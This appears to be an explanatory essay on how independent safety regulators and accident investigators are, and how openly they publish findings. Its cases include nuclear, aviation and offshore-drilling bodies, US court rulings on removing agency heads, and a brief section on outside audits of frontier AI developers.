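# Independence of safety regulators and publication of their findings, in high-hazard industries and frontier AI

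## What safety regulators, investigators and auditors do

Nuclear power stations, airliners, offshore oil platforms and chemical plants can kill many people in one accident, and the people at risk can rarely judge how careful the operator is, so governments set up public bodies to do it for them. A safety regulator is a public body with legal power to set safety rules or to license, inspect or penalise companies. Accident investigators establish why something went wrong. Auditors are outside parties who check a company's controls or claims against a stated standard and report the result.

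These bodies vary considerably in how independent they are of the industry they oversee and the politicians they answer to, and in how much of what they find the public can read. Both questions have recently been raised again about the companies that build the most capable AI models, some of which now let outsiders test their products.

### Five functions

A restaurant illustrates the whole range of this work on a small scale. A legislature, ministry or regulator normally sets the rules, such as how cold a kitchen must keep raw chicken. A licensing authority decides whether the owner may sell alcohol. An inspector from the local council measures the temperature of the fridge. If wedding guests fall ill, public health doctors carry out an accident investigation to trace the dish responsible. A hotel chain that wants to buy the restaurant's desserts may ask for an audit, in which a private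 firm compares the kitchen's records with the chain's hygiene standard.

In hazardous industries, one regulator usually sets the detailed rules, issues licences and carries out inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which writes safety standards for nuclear power worldwide, lists all of these among a regulator's core functions in its 2018 guide, along with reviewing operators' submissions, enforcement, emergency preparedness and communication with the public. Under the guide, the operator has the prime responsibility for safety, and the regulator should avoid doing the operator's work. *Regulatory Independence* (2007), an Institute On Governance report to Canada's nuclear regulator, relays a recommendation that the regulator write precise safety requirements, the operator decide how to meet them, and the regulator check and approve the result.

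Accident investigation more often has its own separate body. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident and significant accidents on railways, roads, pipelines and at sea. It determines the probable cause and recommends changes. It also hears appeals by pilots and mariners against the loss of their certificates, but it does not write rules or issue fines. Christopher Hart, a former chairman, said in a presentation that it "can only recommend" and does not determine blame or liability. An investigator may have to conclude that a bad rule or a lax inspection contributed to a crash, which a regulator would find awkward to write about itself. TR News, a transport research magazine, observed that because the board cannot regulate, its effectiveness depends on its reputation for timely, accurate work and for recommendations that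 people can carry out.

An auditor has no legal power either, unless a law attaches consequences to the audit. It can decline to confirm a company's claim, and how much that hurts the company depends on who finds out.

### Independent of whom?

Canada's nuclear regulator is widely described as independent, but the word does not appear in the Nuclear Safety and Control Act, which established it. The Institute On Governance pointed this out and asked in what respects the regulator is independent, from whom, and how. For a safety body, it helps to ask about four things separately, because a body can be free of one influence but very exposed to another.

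One test of a safety body's independence is whether it also has a duty to promote the industry. An agency told both to expand nuclear power and to regulate it has a standing reason to play down bad news. The IAEA's account of independence centres on separating the regulator from those who promote nuclear technology. It also says that no part of government that develops, promotes or operates nuclear technology should decide or approve the regulator's budget. Similar reasoning can apply to an investigator. According to *What Is The NTSB*, an archived history of the US National Transportation Safety Board, Congress created the board inside the Department of Transportation in 1967 and made it independent of the department in 1974. The department also contains the aviation regulator, whose work the board may have to criticise.

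Freedom from political instruction is harder to define, because every public body works under laws and budgets that politicians make. The IAEA concedes that a regulator cannot be absolutely independent of the rest of government. It asks only that the regulator be free from outside pressure over safety decisions and accountable for how well it does its job. Canada follows this pattern. The cabinet appoints the members of the nuclear commission and may issue general policy directives, but it does not decide individual licences and can remove a member only for cause.

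Politicians have many other ways to influence regulators, including through budgets and appointments. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, surveyed 48 regulators of various kinds in 26 countries and found that 88% received their budget one year at a time. The executive branch appointed the head in most cases, and parliament did in 15%.

A regulator can be independent of ministers and promoters but still rely on the company's staff and see only the information the company chooses to share. The IAEA holds that independent decisions depend greatly on competent employees. It says a regulator needs enough experts of its own to assess what operators submit, and that any outside advisers it hires should have no conflict of interest. Some regulators instead delegate part of the official check to the company's own employees. People also move between jobs at regulators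 and at the companies they oversee. Over half the regulators in the OECD survey placed no restriction on the jobs their professional staff held before or took afterwards, and an inspector who hopes to work for a company has a reason to treat it leniently. Economists use the term "regulatory capture" for a regulator persistently serving the industry instead of the public.

Charging companies fees to fund their regulator can make it less dependent on the government, but it also ties the regulator's income to how well the industry does. The IAEA accepts that a regulator may be funded partly by fees from the companies it oversees, but not that it should depend on fines, because it would then gain financially from violations. Among the experts whom the Institute On Governance reviewed, some favoured fees as a stable income outside the government's control, while others thought uncertain fee income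 would make it hard to recruit and keep good staff. The effect of company money on independence depends largely on whether the company can refuse to pay. A company that must pay a levy cannot take its money to a more lenient regulator, whereas one that hires its own auditor can often hire a different one next time.

### Independence on paper and in practice

Constitutions and statutes mainly affect a regulator's formal independence, which depends on who appoints and removes its leaders, how long they serve, who controls its budget, and who may overturn its decisions. Actual independence is how far the regulator decides against the wishes of government or industry when its evidence supports doing so. Political scientists have tried to measure how closely formal and actual independence are related, with differing results.

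Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, compared the formal independence of 16 European regulators with their independence in practice. They based the formal score on legal provisions such as terms of office and dismissal procedures, and the practical score on signs such as partisan appointments, outside influence on regulation and how often people moved between the agency and politics. Differences in formal independence accounted for only about 5% of the variation in the practical score. Germany's financial regulator was more independent in practice than on paper, while Sweden's was less so. Gilardi and Maggetti concluded that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice.

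Hanretty and Koop (2013), in *Shall the law set them free?*, found instead that formal independence is an important determinant of actual independence in Western Europe, along with the rule of law and the number of political actors who can block a policy change. They used a narrower proxy for actual independence, based on data about the appointment of agencies' chief executives.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because legal protection can help on average without guaranteeing anything in a given case. The Gilardi and Maggetti comparison also covers only 16 regulators, too few to settle the average effect. Its slope is 0.37 with a standard error of 0.43, which is consistent with either no effect or a strong one. A bigger limitation here is that these regulators oversee finance, competition and telecommunications, not reactors or aircraft. In Gilardi's wider data, regulators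 of food safety and the environment had weaker formal protection than those of energy, telecoms and finance, so evidence from the second group may not apply to safety regulators.

A fixed term in a US statute is also weak evidence of how secure a board member is. In March 2026 the White House dismissed Todd Inman from the NTSB, although his term ran to the end of 2027. *White House says it fired NTSB member over misconduct* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the White House cited drinking on the job, harassment of staff and missed meetings, and that Inman denied all of it and called the firing "a political hit job." Three months later the Supreme Court removed much of the doubt about a president's power over such posts, as Newhouse reported in *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules* (2026). Neither event shows that anyone altered a crash finding.

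### Who may read the findings

Publication comes in degrees too, and it helps to think of them as a ladder.

- Nobody outside the body that did the work learns the result.
- The company learns it and may fix the problem, or not.
- The regulator learns it as well, and can order a repair or impose a penalty.
- The public gets a summary or a redacted version, enough to know the conclusion but seldom enough to dispute it.
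- The public gets the full report with reasons, so that an outside engineer can follow the steps from evidence to conclusion and say where they fail.

Different readers can receive different amounts of detail from the same report, an arrangement usually called tiered disclosure. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that boards and executives of AI companies, and in some cases regulators, should receive the complete audit report, while everyone else gets a summary or a redacted version.

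In *The Characteristics of a Trusted Nuclear Regulator* (2024), the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency asks regulators to explain their decisions in plain language, and warns that publishing large amounts of information without context is not transparency. It accepts that some material must stay secret, but wants regulators to be open about what is restricted, because otherwise people may suspect them of protecting a licensee. The IAEA lists documenting and disseminating decisions, with their legal and technical justification, among the mechanisms that can protect a regulator's independence. This is plausible, because a minister who wants a different decision will find it harder to get one once the engineers' reasoning is published.

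Regulators and investigators may hold findings, supporting data and incident reports, and the law can treat the publication of each differently. A finding is a conclusion, for example that a crew misread an instrument. The supporting data are the recordings, measurements and interviews behind that conclusion. An incident report comes earlier, when a pilot, plant operator or company notifies someone that something went wrong, often before anyone knows why. Some schemes promise confidentiality to the person who reports. According to the website PolicyRisk's summary of the US statute, the NTSB's accident reports, factual records and recommendations are public, while certain cockpit voice recordings are protected from disclosure. A reader can therefore have the complete conclusion and much of the evidence without access to those recordings.

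Some independent bodies publish their findings and some conceal them, and the same is true of dependent bodies. In *Measuring the democratic qualities of regulatory bodies*, Maman, Jordana and colleagues (2025) scored 49 regulators of food safety, data protection and finance in nine countries. They found only weak correlations between transparency, accountability, participation and inclusiveness, and frequent gaps between rules and practice. These results give some reason for caution about assuming that independent bodies are more open, but the study did not score independence from industry, so it does not test that assumption directly.

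| | Public can read the findings | Findings stay confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Body independent of the companies it checks | NTSB accident reports | Federal Reserve ratings of individual banks |
| Companies check themselves or one another | An AI developer's system card | Peer reviews by the World Association of Nuclear Operators |

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is a financial regulator rather than a safety one. It examines banks and rates their soundness, but US rules bar the banks from disclosing their ratings. A system card is a public document in which an AI company describes a model's behaviour and risks, but the company decides what goes in. The nuclear association is made up of plant operators, whose staff review one another's plants in confidence.

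The table's rows are less detailed than the four questions above. For instance, the NTSB can admit outside parties to an investigation, often including the airline and the manufacturer. These parties know the aircraft best but also have the most to lose from the result.

### Frontier AI developers, evaluations and audits

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer medical questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The definition of "frontier" is partly a matter of convention. Brundage and colleagues count models no more than a year behind the state of the art as frontier, and each law sets its own threshold.

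An evaluation tests such a model or the safeguards around it. The tester might give the model a set of software flaws and count how many it can exploit, or try a few hundred ways to get it to explain how to make a poison. The result applies to one version of the model under one set of conditions, so a later update or new tools can make the result out of date.

An audit of the company covers much more. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. An audit may include an evaluation, but testing a model cannot show whether a thief could copy it from the company's servers, whether managers overruled the safety team to meet a launch date, or whether staff already use a more powerful, unreleased model. For that, an auditor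 needs records, interviews and access to internal systems, all of which the developer controls. The proposal's 48 signatories include employees of organisations that test AI models commercially, so some of them would stand to gain if audits became routine. They nevertheless criticise current practice, saying that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products, and that developers who grant deeper access can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

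## Separating the regulator from those who promote the industry

Governments have often given one agency the job of building up a hazardous industry and the job of keeping it safe. In the early years this can look sensible, because few people understand the technology and most of them already work for the agency. The argument for splitting the two jobs runs as follows:

1. An agency with both duties must sometimes give up growth for safety, or safety for growth.
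2. Growth is visible and safety is not. A minister can count reactors, barrels and revenue, but nobody can point to the accident that an inspection prevented.
3. Safety therefore tends to lose inside the agency, unless another body speaks for it.

The case for separation is open to dispute. People who promote an industry have their own reason to care about safety, since one bad accident can ruin them. Accidents also draw a lot of attention to safety, at least for a while. And the separate body could be a court, a legislature or a panel of experts instead of a regulator.

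The US Atomic Energy Commission, Japan's nuclear safety agency and the US Minerals Management Service are all famous for their failures, so their histories can show how a combined agency goes wrong, but not how often this happens.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run a government monopoly that mostly made weapons. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and told the AEC to keep making weapons, encourage the new industry, and protect the public from it. In the present regulator's official history, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, its historians Walker and Wellock (2010) judge that these duties "proved to be incompatible" within a single agency.

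The AEC's leaders knew that an accident could set the industry back years, and they said in public that one might happen. But they were also under pressure from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw them in Congress and kept threatening to make the government build reactors if companies were too slow. In 1955 one commissioner, Willard Libby, said the great hazard was that unnecessary regulation might kill the technology at birth.

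The conflict came into the open a year later. A group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, an advanced design with which engineers had little experience, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that there was too little information to be confident the reactor could run there without endangering the public. In June 1956 the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, was trying to convince a congressional committee that industry was making progress. He let slip that he would attend the groundbreaking on 8 August, although his agency had not yet decided whether to allow the reactor.

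The AEC refused to give Michigan's governor the experts' report, and offered it to the Joint Committee only in confidence. On 2 August the commissioners voted three to one to approve a conditional construction permit. Harold Vance, who voted for it, conceded that the commission would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied about safety, but said waiting "might delay a very important program."

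Walker and Wellock's explanation is close to the second premise. In their account, officials found it easier to assume that someone would eventually solve the safety problems than that someone would build the reactors. The third premise needs qualifying, because the expert panel also spoke for safety. It had given a clear warning, but it could not refuse a permit, and the AEC controlled who read its report.

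Congress's first remedy was to make reactor licensing more public. A 1957 law made the panel a statutory body, required the AEC to publish the panel's reports on licence applications, and required a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC disliked these changes but accepted them because they came with an accident insurance scheme that it badly wanted. The Joint Committee's staff had also considered splitting the agency but advised against it, mainly because they doubted that a purely regulatory body could recruit enough qualified people. Instead, the AEC put regulation under a separate director in 1961 and moved it to a different site in 1963.

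Even accident research could turn into public relations. An early AEC study estimated that a severe accident might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage, and critics quoted it constantly. Refuting it became a priority, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. When the Joint Committee asked for an update in 1964, the new estimates were worse because reactors had grown larger.

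Larger reactors also made emergency cooling more important. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, so if the normal coolant escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core before it melts. In 1967 an AEC task force acknowledged that a melted core might break through the containment building, which engineers had until then treated as the last line of defence. The public's safety now depended mainly on emergency cooling, which the AEC had done little to test. The AEC nevertheless moved money from emergency cooling research to the fast breeder reactor.

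In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho finally ran some small tests, using an electrically heated core nine inches long; a power reactor's core is 144 inches. Steam pressure held back the emergency water, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The rig was too unlike a real reactor to show that real systems would fail, but nobody had predicted the result, and that cast doubt on the AEC's methods for calculating what would happen in an accident. The AEC tried to keep the tests from the public and even from the Joint Committee. At the time, utilities were complaining about slow licensing, and the AEC's chairman was seeking President Nixon's support for the breeder reactor.

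The news came out anyway, and the AEC held public hearings that lasted 135 days. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the AEC, sent Daniel Ford to testify. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (2019) quotes him as astonished by how many people in the AEC's own laboratories disagreed with its official position. The agency's leaders decided how to respond to these internal doubts.

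The AEC did not always put growth first. Walker and Wellock credit its regulatory staff with imposing strict requirements over the industry's protests. In 1971 the AEC proposed cutting permitted radioactive releases from power plants about a hundredfold, although most radiation experts already thought the risk small. But public distrust threatened the industry's growth by then, so the AEC had a promotional reason to look strict.

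By 1974 both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted to split the AEC, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) history page. Critics compared the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse, while Nixon, facing an oil embargo, wanted an agency that would license plants faster. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. It gave regulation to the new NRC and the AEC's other work to an energy research agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). In the act, *Public Law 93-438* (1974), Congress declared the separation to be in the public interest and asked for an orderly transfer that would leave enough technical resources, since the old worry about recruitment remained.

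Walker and Wellock think the split made it harder for development goals to override safety judgments. In January 1979, for example, the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary of a reassuring AEC-commissioned study of accident risks.

Two months later, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. A valve had stuck open, and the operators, whose instruments did not clearly show what was happening, cut the emergency cooling to a very low flow. Both the AEC and the NRC had assumed that a break in a large pipe was the most likely cause of such an accident, and had paid little attention to small faults made worse by human error. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had collected the reports and passed on the lessons. Separating a regulator from those who promote the industry protects its judgment from being overruled, but does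 not correct that judgment when it is wrong.

### Japan's safety agency and Fukushima

Until 2012 the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated Japan's reactors from inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which promoted nuclear power. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the electricity at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Without power the operators could not cool the reactors, and three cores were badly damaged. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

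Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed a commission independent of the bureaucracy to investigate the Fukushima nuclear accident. The commission interviewed 1,167 people. In *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012), it called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

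The commission found that NISA and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could knock out all the plant's power. NISA also knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this, but gave it no specific instructions. It let TEPCO strengthen the plant against earthquakes at its own pace, and none of the required work on the first three reactors had been done by the time of the accident. NISA told operators that they need not plan for a complete loss of power because it was so unlikely, then asked them to write the justification for leaving it out. The commission obtained proof of this only by using parliament's legal power to demand documents, after NISA had failed to answer several requests.

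The commission treated NISA's position inside METI as something that made matters worse, but not as the main cause. It put more weight on TEPCO, which fought new rules through the electricity companies' lobbying association because the rules might interrupt operations or weaken its position in lawsuits. The regulators also knew too little to argue with the companies, and had promised for so long that nuclear plants were safe that a new safety rule would have embarrassed them.

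Japan's second safety body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, was in the Cabinet Office, outside the ministry that promoted the industry (METI). Its job included checking NISA's work, but it ended up protecting the industry's plans for much the same reasons as NISA did inside METI. In 2006 it began to bring its disaster guidelines into line with international standards. It then became worried that extra precautions would alarm residents who had heard many assurances about safety, and that this alarm would lead them to oppose a plan to use plutonium fuel. It had still not finished its review when the tsunami came.

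In June 2012, shortly before the commission reported, the Diet passed a law creating a new regulator. The Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced both older bodies that September, and the government attached it to the Environment Ministry, which did not promote nuclear power. The commission warned in its report that new names and new people would not be enough unless the regulators also changed how they behaved.

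### The Minerals Management Service

The US Department of the Interior set up the Minerals Management Service in 1982 to manage oil and gas in federal waters. The agency leased areas of seabed to companies, collected the money they owed the government, and regulated the safety of their drilling. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig operated for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people and released millions of barrels of oil.

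Reviews by the department and by a presidential commission called for "fundamental" reforms, including separating safety enforcement from lease sales, according to E&E News' *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*. The department split the service into an office for revenue, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management for leasing and environmental reviews, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement for safety.

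That arrangement lasted about fifteen years. On 10 July 2026 the Interior Secretary, Doug Burgum, signed an order that merged the leasing and safety bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration. The Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* makes one director responsible for both leasing and safety, and gives the director nine months to settle the new structure, including clear internal lines of authority for safety enforcement. Revenue collection stays in its separate office, explicitly to avoid conflicts of interest, but the government no longer applies that reasoning to leasing.

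The department gives two reasons. It says that separate bureaus duplicated managers, computer systems and support staff, and made it harder to send people where they were needed. It also argues that the reviews of the disaster traced its root causes mainly to the companies' failures, not to how the old service was organised.

The first reason is plausible. Jim Noe, an energy lawyer quoted in Holland & Knight's *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge* (2026), said that people had talked about reuniting the bureaus ever since the split, and that the oil industry was not behind the move. The second reason is weaker, because a regulator exists to catch companies' mistakes, and a weak one can allow the mistakes that cause a blowout to continue. The reviews that blamed the companies also called for the separation.

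The order lists the administration's "energy dominance" priorities among the merger's aims, and the Associated Press (2026) reported that the department expected faster permitting. Investigators who had examined the old service warned that the merger could harm safety (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). Democratic lawmakers asked Congress's audit office to examine whether the department was "collapsing the firewall" between development and safety (Rep. Jared Huffman's office, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). The administration has also proposed cutting the two bureaus' combined staff by 20%. E&E News put the workforce at about 1,000, down from 1,500 under President Biden. The new agency will also have to set up and police offshore mining. If safety gets worse, it will be hard to tell whether the merger or the lack of inspectors was the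 cause.

The Department of the Interior's *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration* promises that existing safety requirements will stay in force. The department has since proposed loosening a 2016 rule on exploratory drilling in the Arctic, which it describes as consistent with the merger order. The merger shows that a minister can undo by order a separation that a minister made by order, whereas only Congress can repeal the statute that divided the AEC. Neither the merger nor the proposed rule change yet shows that offshore drilling has become more dangerous.

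### The international rules

For nuclear power, separation is also an international obligation. The main rules differ in what they ask for and in who checks.

| Rule | What the state must do | How others check |
|---|---|---|
| Convention on Nuclear Safety (1994), Article 8 | Take appropriate steps to ensure "an effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy | Each country reports on itself, and the others question it at meetings at least every three years |
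| IAEA safety requirements, Requirement 4 of the part on government and regulation | Ensure that the regulator is effectively independent in its safety decisions, and functionally separate from bodies that could unduly influence them | Foreign regulators review the country when its government invites them |
| Euratom nuclear safety directive, Article 5(2)(a) | Keep the regulator functionally separate from any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy, and ensure that it neither seeks nor takes instructions from one | EU countries report to the European Commission and must invite a foreign review at least every ten years |

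The convention binds the countries that have joined it but carries no penalties. Most countries choose to follow the IAEA's requirements. The directive is EU law, so the Commission can take a government to court for ignoring it.

"Functional" separation means that different people do the two jobs under different instructions. It does not require a free-standing agency. The European Commission's *Implementation of Directive 2009/71/Euratom* (2022) describes several ways countries comply. Many, including France, Spain and Sweden, have a regulator that is separate from every ministry. Many others have an agency supervised by a ministry with no stake in nuclear energy, such as environment or health. In a few countries, the regulator is a department of such a ministry.

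Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, a public corporation, answers to Parliament through the Department for Work and Pensions, which has no role in promoting nuclear power. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Office for Nuclear Regulation* (2022), an independently led review, found that the arrangement worked well and noted that an IAEA team had assessed the regulator's independence favourably in 2019.

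The checks rely heavily on what governments choose to reveal. The European Commission found that most countries where a ministry supervises the regulator gave little detail about that supervision. Japan joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety in the 1990s and received an IAEA review team in 2007, but NISA was still inside METI when the tsunami struck. Foreign reviews can still matter where a government is willing to act. The European Commission lists Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and several other countries that have recently reorganised their regulators, partly to make them more independent or to respond to IAEA reviewers.

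### Delay, and a shared outlook

A regulator with no duty to promote the industry may become too cautious. It will be blamed if it approves a reactor that later fails, but if it spends ten years reviewing a reactor that would have been safe, hardly any of the people harmed by the delay, who pay more for electricity or breathe smoke from a coal plant, will trace the harm to the regulator. This reverses the second premise, because the benefits of growth are hard to see for an agency that deals only with safety. A similar complaint motivated President Trump's 2025 order to reform the NRC.

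American history does not show how much delay separation causes. The average time to process a construction permit rose from about a year in 1965 to more than 18 months in 1970, when the AEC still both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Its regulatory staff had grown by about half, and its caseload by about 600%. After the split and a pause in licensing following Three Mile Island, the NRC licensed more than 40 reactors to operate at full power in the nine years from August 1980. But utilities had ordered most of those reactors long before, and as of 1986 they had placed no new orders since 1978. Regulation may have contributed to the lack of orders, as may the two accidents and the collapse in public support.

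Some countries deal with the problem by leaving the final decision to the government. The European Commission reports that in a few EU states the government issues the licence after the regulator has assessed safety. The regulator can then consider only how dangerous the plant is, while ministers decide whether the electricity is worth the danger. Ministers may choose badly, but if the assessment is public, voters can see what risk the ministers accepted. The British review suggested a milder approach, in which the safety regulator would work with the energy ministry and the energy markets regulator on how to take security of supply into account without compromising safety.

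The other common objection is that separate bodies can still think alike. Much of the relevant expertise is in the industry, so a new agency may have to recruit its engineers there. Japan's new regulator has rules against secondees from industry handling their own employer's business, but it has still placed some of them in its licensing departments. *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026), a statement by the anti-nuclear campaign group CNIC, criticises this practice.

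Moving an agency to another ministry does little about this. The Diet's commission wanted a permanent parliamentary committee to hold regular hearings with the regulators, outside academics and others with a stake in nuclear power. Independent experts with experience beyond Japan would advise the committee, so that its members would not have to rely on the regulators to explain what good regulation is.

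## Protecting the regulator from political direction

Even when a regulator is outside every ministry that promotes its industry, politicians still appoint its leaders, vote on its budget and can rewrite its powers. Legislatures have tried to stop politicians from using this influence to steer individual safety decisions, mainly by giving the regulator's leaders fixed terms, limiting when they can be dismissed, securing its budget, and letting it make decisions without ministers' approval.

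### What each protection prevents

Fixed terms stop a new government from replacing a regulator's whole leadership as soon as it takes office. Terms often outlast an election, and on most boards they end in different years. Members of the NTSB serve five years. Commissioners of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, serve seven, and governors of the Federal Reserve serve 14. The possibility of reappointment weakens this protection, because a commissioner who wants a second term has a reason not to annoy whoever grants it.

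A fixed term gives a commissioner little protection if the government can end it early, so many statutes allow removal only for cause. The usual American wording is "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." Under this wording, a president can dismiss a commissioner for failing to turn up for work, but not for refusing a licence the president wanted.

How well a for-cause removal rule protects a regulator depends on who judges the cause and who holds the office during the dispute. In August 2025 President Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, over alleged mortgage fraud, and government lawyers argued that no court could review his reasons. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court rejected this argument and held that Cook was entitled to notice of the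 charges and a chance to answer them, and that a court could keep her in office while she fought the case.

In May 2025 the White House sent Alvin Brown of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) a short email ending his appointment immediately, without giving a reason. He sued a month later and lost in October 2026. His term had only two months left by then, so even a successful appeal would probably come too late to reinstate him.

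Control over its own budget protects a regulator from a government that would cut its funding instead of disputing its decisions. A budget cut is harder to contest than a dismissal because the government does not have to accuse anyone of wrongdoing. Few regulators have this control, and charging fees to industry is not enough to provide it. The NRC recovers most of its costs from the companies it licenses, but Congress decides how much it may spend.

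If a regulator has to clear its decisions with political officials, they can delay or rewrite a draft rule before the public sees it, and outsiders may never learn which parts the engineers wrote. For decades, US presidents exempted independent commissions from White House review of their draft rules. In February 2025, President Trump ordered the commissions to start submitting significant draft rules for review.

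### The dismissal of Linda Keen

Canada's cabinet can remove a member of the nuclear safety commission only for cause. In January 2008 it nevertheless dismissed the commission's president, Linda Keen, after a dispute over a single reactor.

The reactor, at Chalk River in Ontario, was 50 years old and belonged to a state-owned company, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. It made a large share of the world's medical isotopes, the radioactive materials that doctors use to scan hearts and find cancers. It shut down for maintenance in November 2007. The commission's staff then found that the company had not connected two cooling pumps to an emergency power supply built to survive an earthquake, although its licence required this. The reactor stayed shut, and because these isotopes decay too quickly to stockpile, hospitals soon began to postpone scans.

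Keen held that the commission could not allow a restart until the company had met the condition or made an adequate safety case for running without it. Gary Lunn, the natural resources minister, pressed her to find a quicker way, and the cabinet issued a directive telling the commission to take account of patients' need for isotopes. In mid-December Parliament passed an emergency law that let the reactor run for 120 days without the upgrade, and it restarted within days. Lunn then wrote to Keen that he was considering her removal. The cabinet dismissed her late on 15 January, the day before she was due to testify to a parliamentary committee about the affair.

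The government argued that a regulator responsible for health should consider everyone's health. Patients were missing scans every day, while the pumps would matter only if an earthquake cut off the normal power. The reactor had run for a long time without the connection, and the commission had failed to notice. Lunn thought Keen should have seen the urgency and moved faster.

Keen replied that the commission's job was to judge the reactor's safety, and that the supply of isotopes was a matter for ministers. She put the risk of fuel failure at about one in 1,000 per year, a thousand times the international benchmark. She thought a minister interferes with a licensing tribunal by calling its head about a pending case and then threatening her job.

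She challenged the dismissal and lost. In 2009 the Federal Court held that the protection against removal covered her seat as a member of the commission, but that she had served as its president at the government's pleasure. She had remained an ordinary member after the dismissal, until she resigned in 2008. The ruling shows that a statute can protect every member of a board from removal and still leave its most influential post open to pressure.

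The emergency law is easier to defend than the dismissal, because Parliament heard the regulator's objection, decided that the patients mattered more, and took responsibility in a public vote. When the cabinet dismissed Keen a month later, the reactor was already running, so her removal did not help the patients. It may well have made her successors more careful about refusing a minister, though that is hard to measure.

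### Trump v. Slaughter

In the United States, regulators' protection against dismissal rested on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case about an FTC commissioner. The Supreme Court held that Congress could forbid the president to remove FTC commissioners without cause, because the agency's work was partly like a legislature's and partly like a court's. Congress later used the same design for dozens of other agencies, including the NRC and the NTSB.

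Soon after his second term began in 2025, Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her, six to three, and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the Supreme Court majority that the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president. He reasoned that officials who carry out the law use that power on the president's behalf, so they must answer to the president, who can hold them to account only if he can dismiss them. Roberts held that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies in its own tribunal, and sues in the government's name.

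The NRC writes binding rules, grants and refuses licences and imposes fines, so this reasoning very probably applies to its commissioners. But the ruling did not formally strike down their protection from dismissal. *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies that oversee energy* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) cites Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School, who made the same point about the federal electricity regulator. He said a court would settle the question only after a president dismissed a commissioner and the commissioner sued.

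Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, argued that the other protections depend on protection from dismissal. Congress often requires a commission to include members of both parties, but a president can evade this requirement by firing everyone from the other party, and could even leave a board with only its chair. She named the NRC and the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, among the bodies likely to lose their independence.

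The same day, the Court ruled five to four in Cook's case that the limits on removing Federal Reserve governors are constitutional. The majority relied on the precedent of two national banks, which early Congresses had set up and kept largely free of presidential control, and saw the Federal Reserve as their successor. Sotomayor, who joined that ruling, asked in her *Slaughter* dissent why the same caution about political interference should apply only to monetary policy. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the Court may look for similar founding-era precedents when other officials claim protection, but nuclear and aviation regulators will struggle to find any.

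### Could an accident investigator keep its protection?

Roberts left open a possible exception to the rule for an agency exercising "no part of the executive power," and wrote that this idea was all that remained of the 1935 case. He also cited an older decision in which the Court had contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature," which might merely assist Congress. Justice Clarence Thomas did not join the part of the opinion containing that citation, so five justices support it.

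An investigator that only finds causes and makes recommendations looks like a good candidate for protection from removal by the president. A year before *Slaughter*, Democracy Forward, the legal group representing Brown, argued in its *Alvin Brown v Trump Complaint* (2025) that NTSB members do not exercise substantial executive power. Fortune (2025) reported the administration's position that the president should be able to choose his team at every executive agency.

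On 31 October 2026 Judge Dabney Friedrich, of the federal district court in Washington, ruled for the administration in *Brown v. Trump*. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, she held that under *Slaughter* NTSB members wield executive power, so Congress cannot protect them from removal. She also dismissed Brown's claim of racial discrimination.

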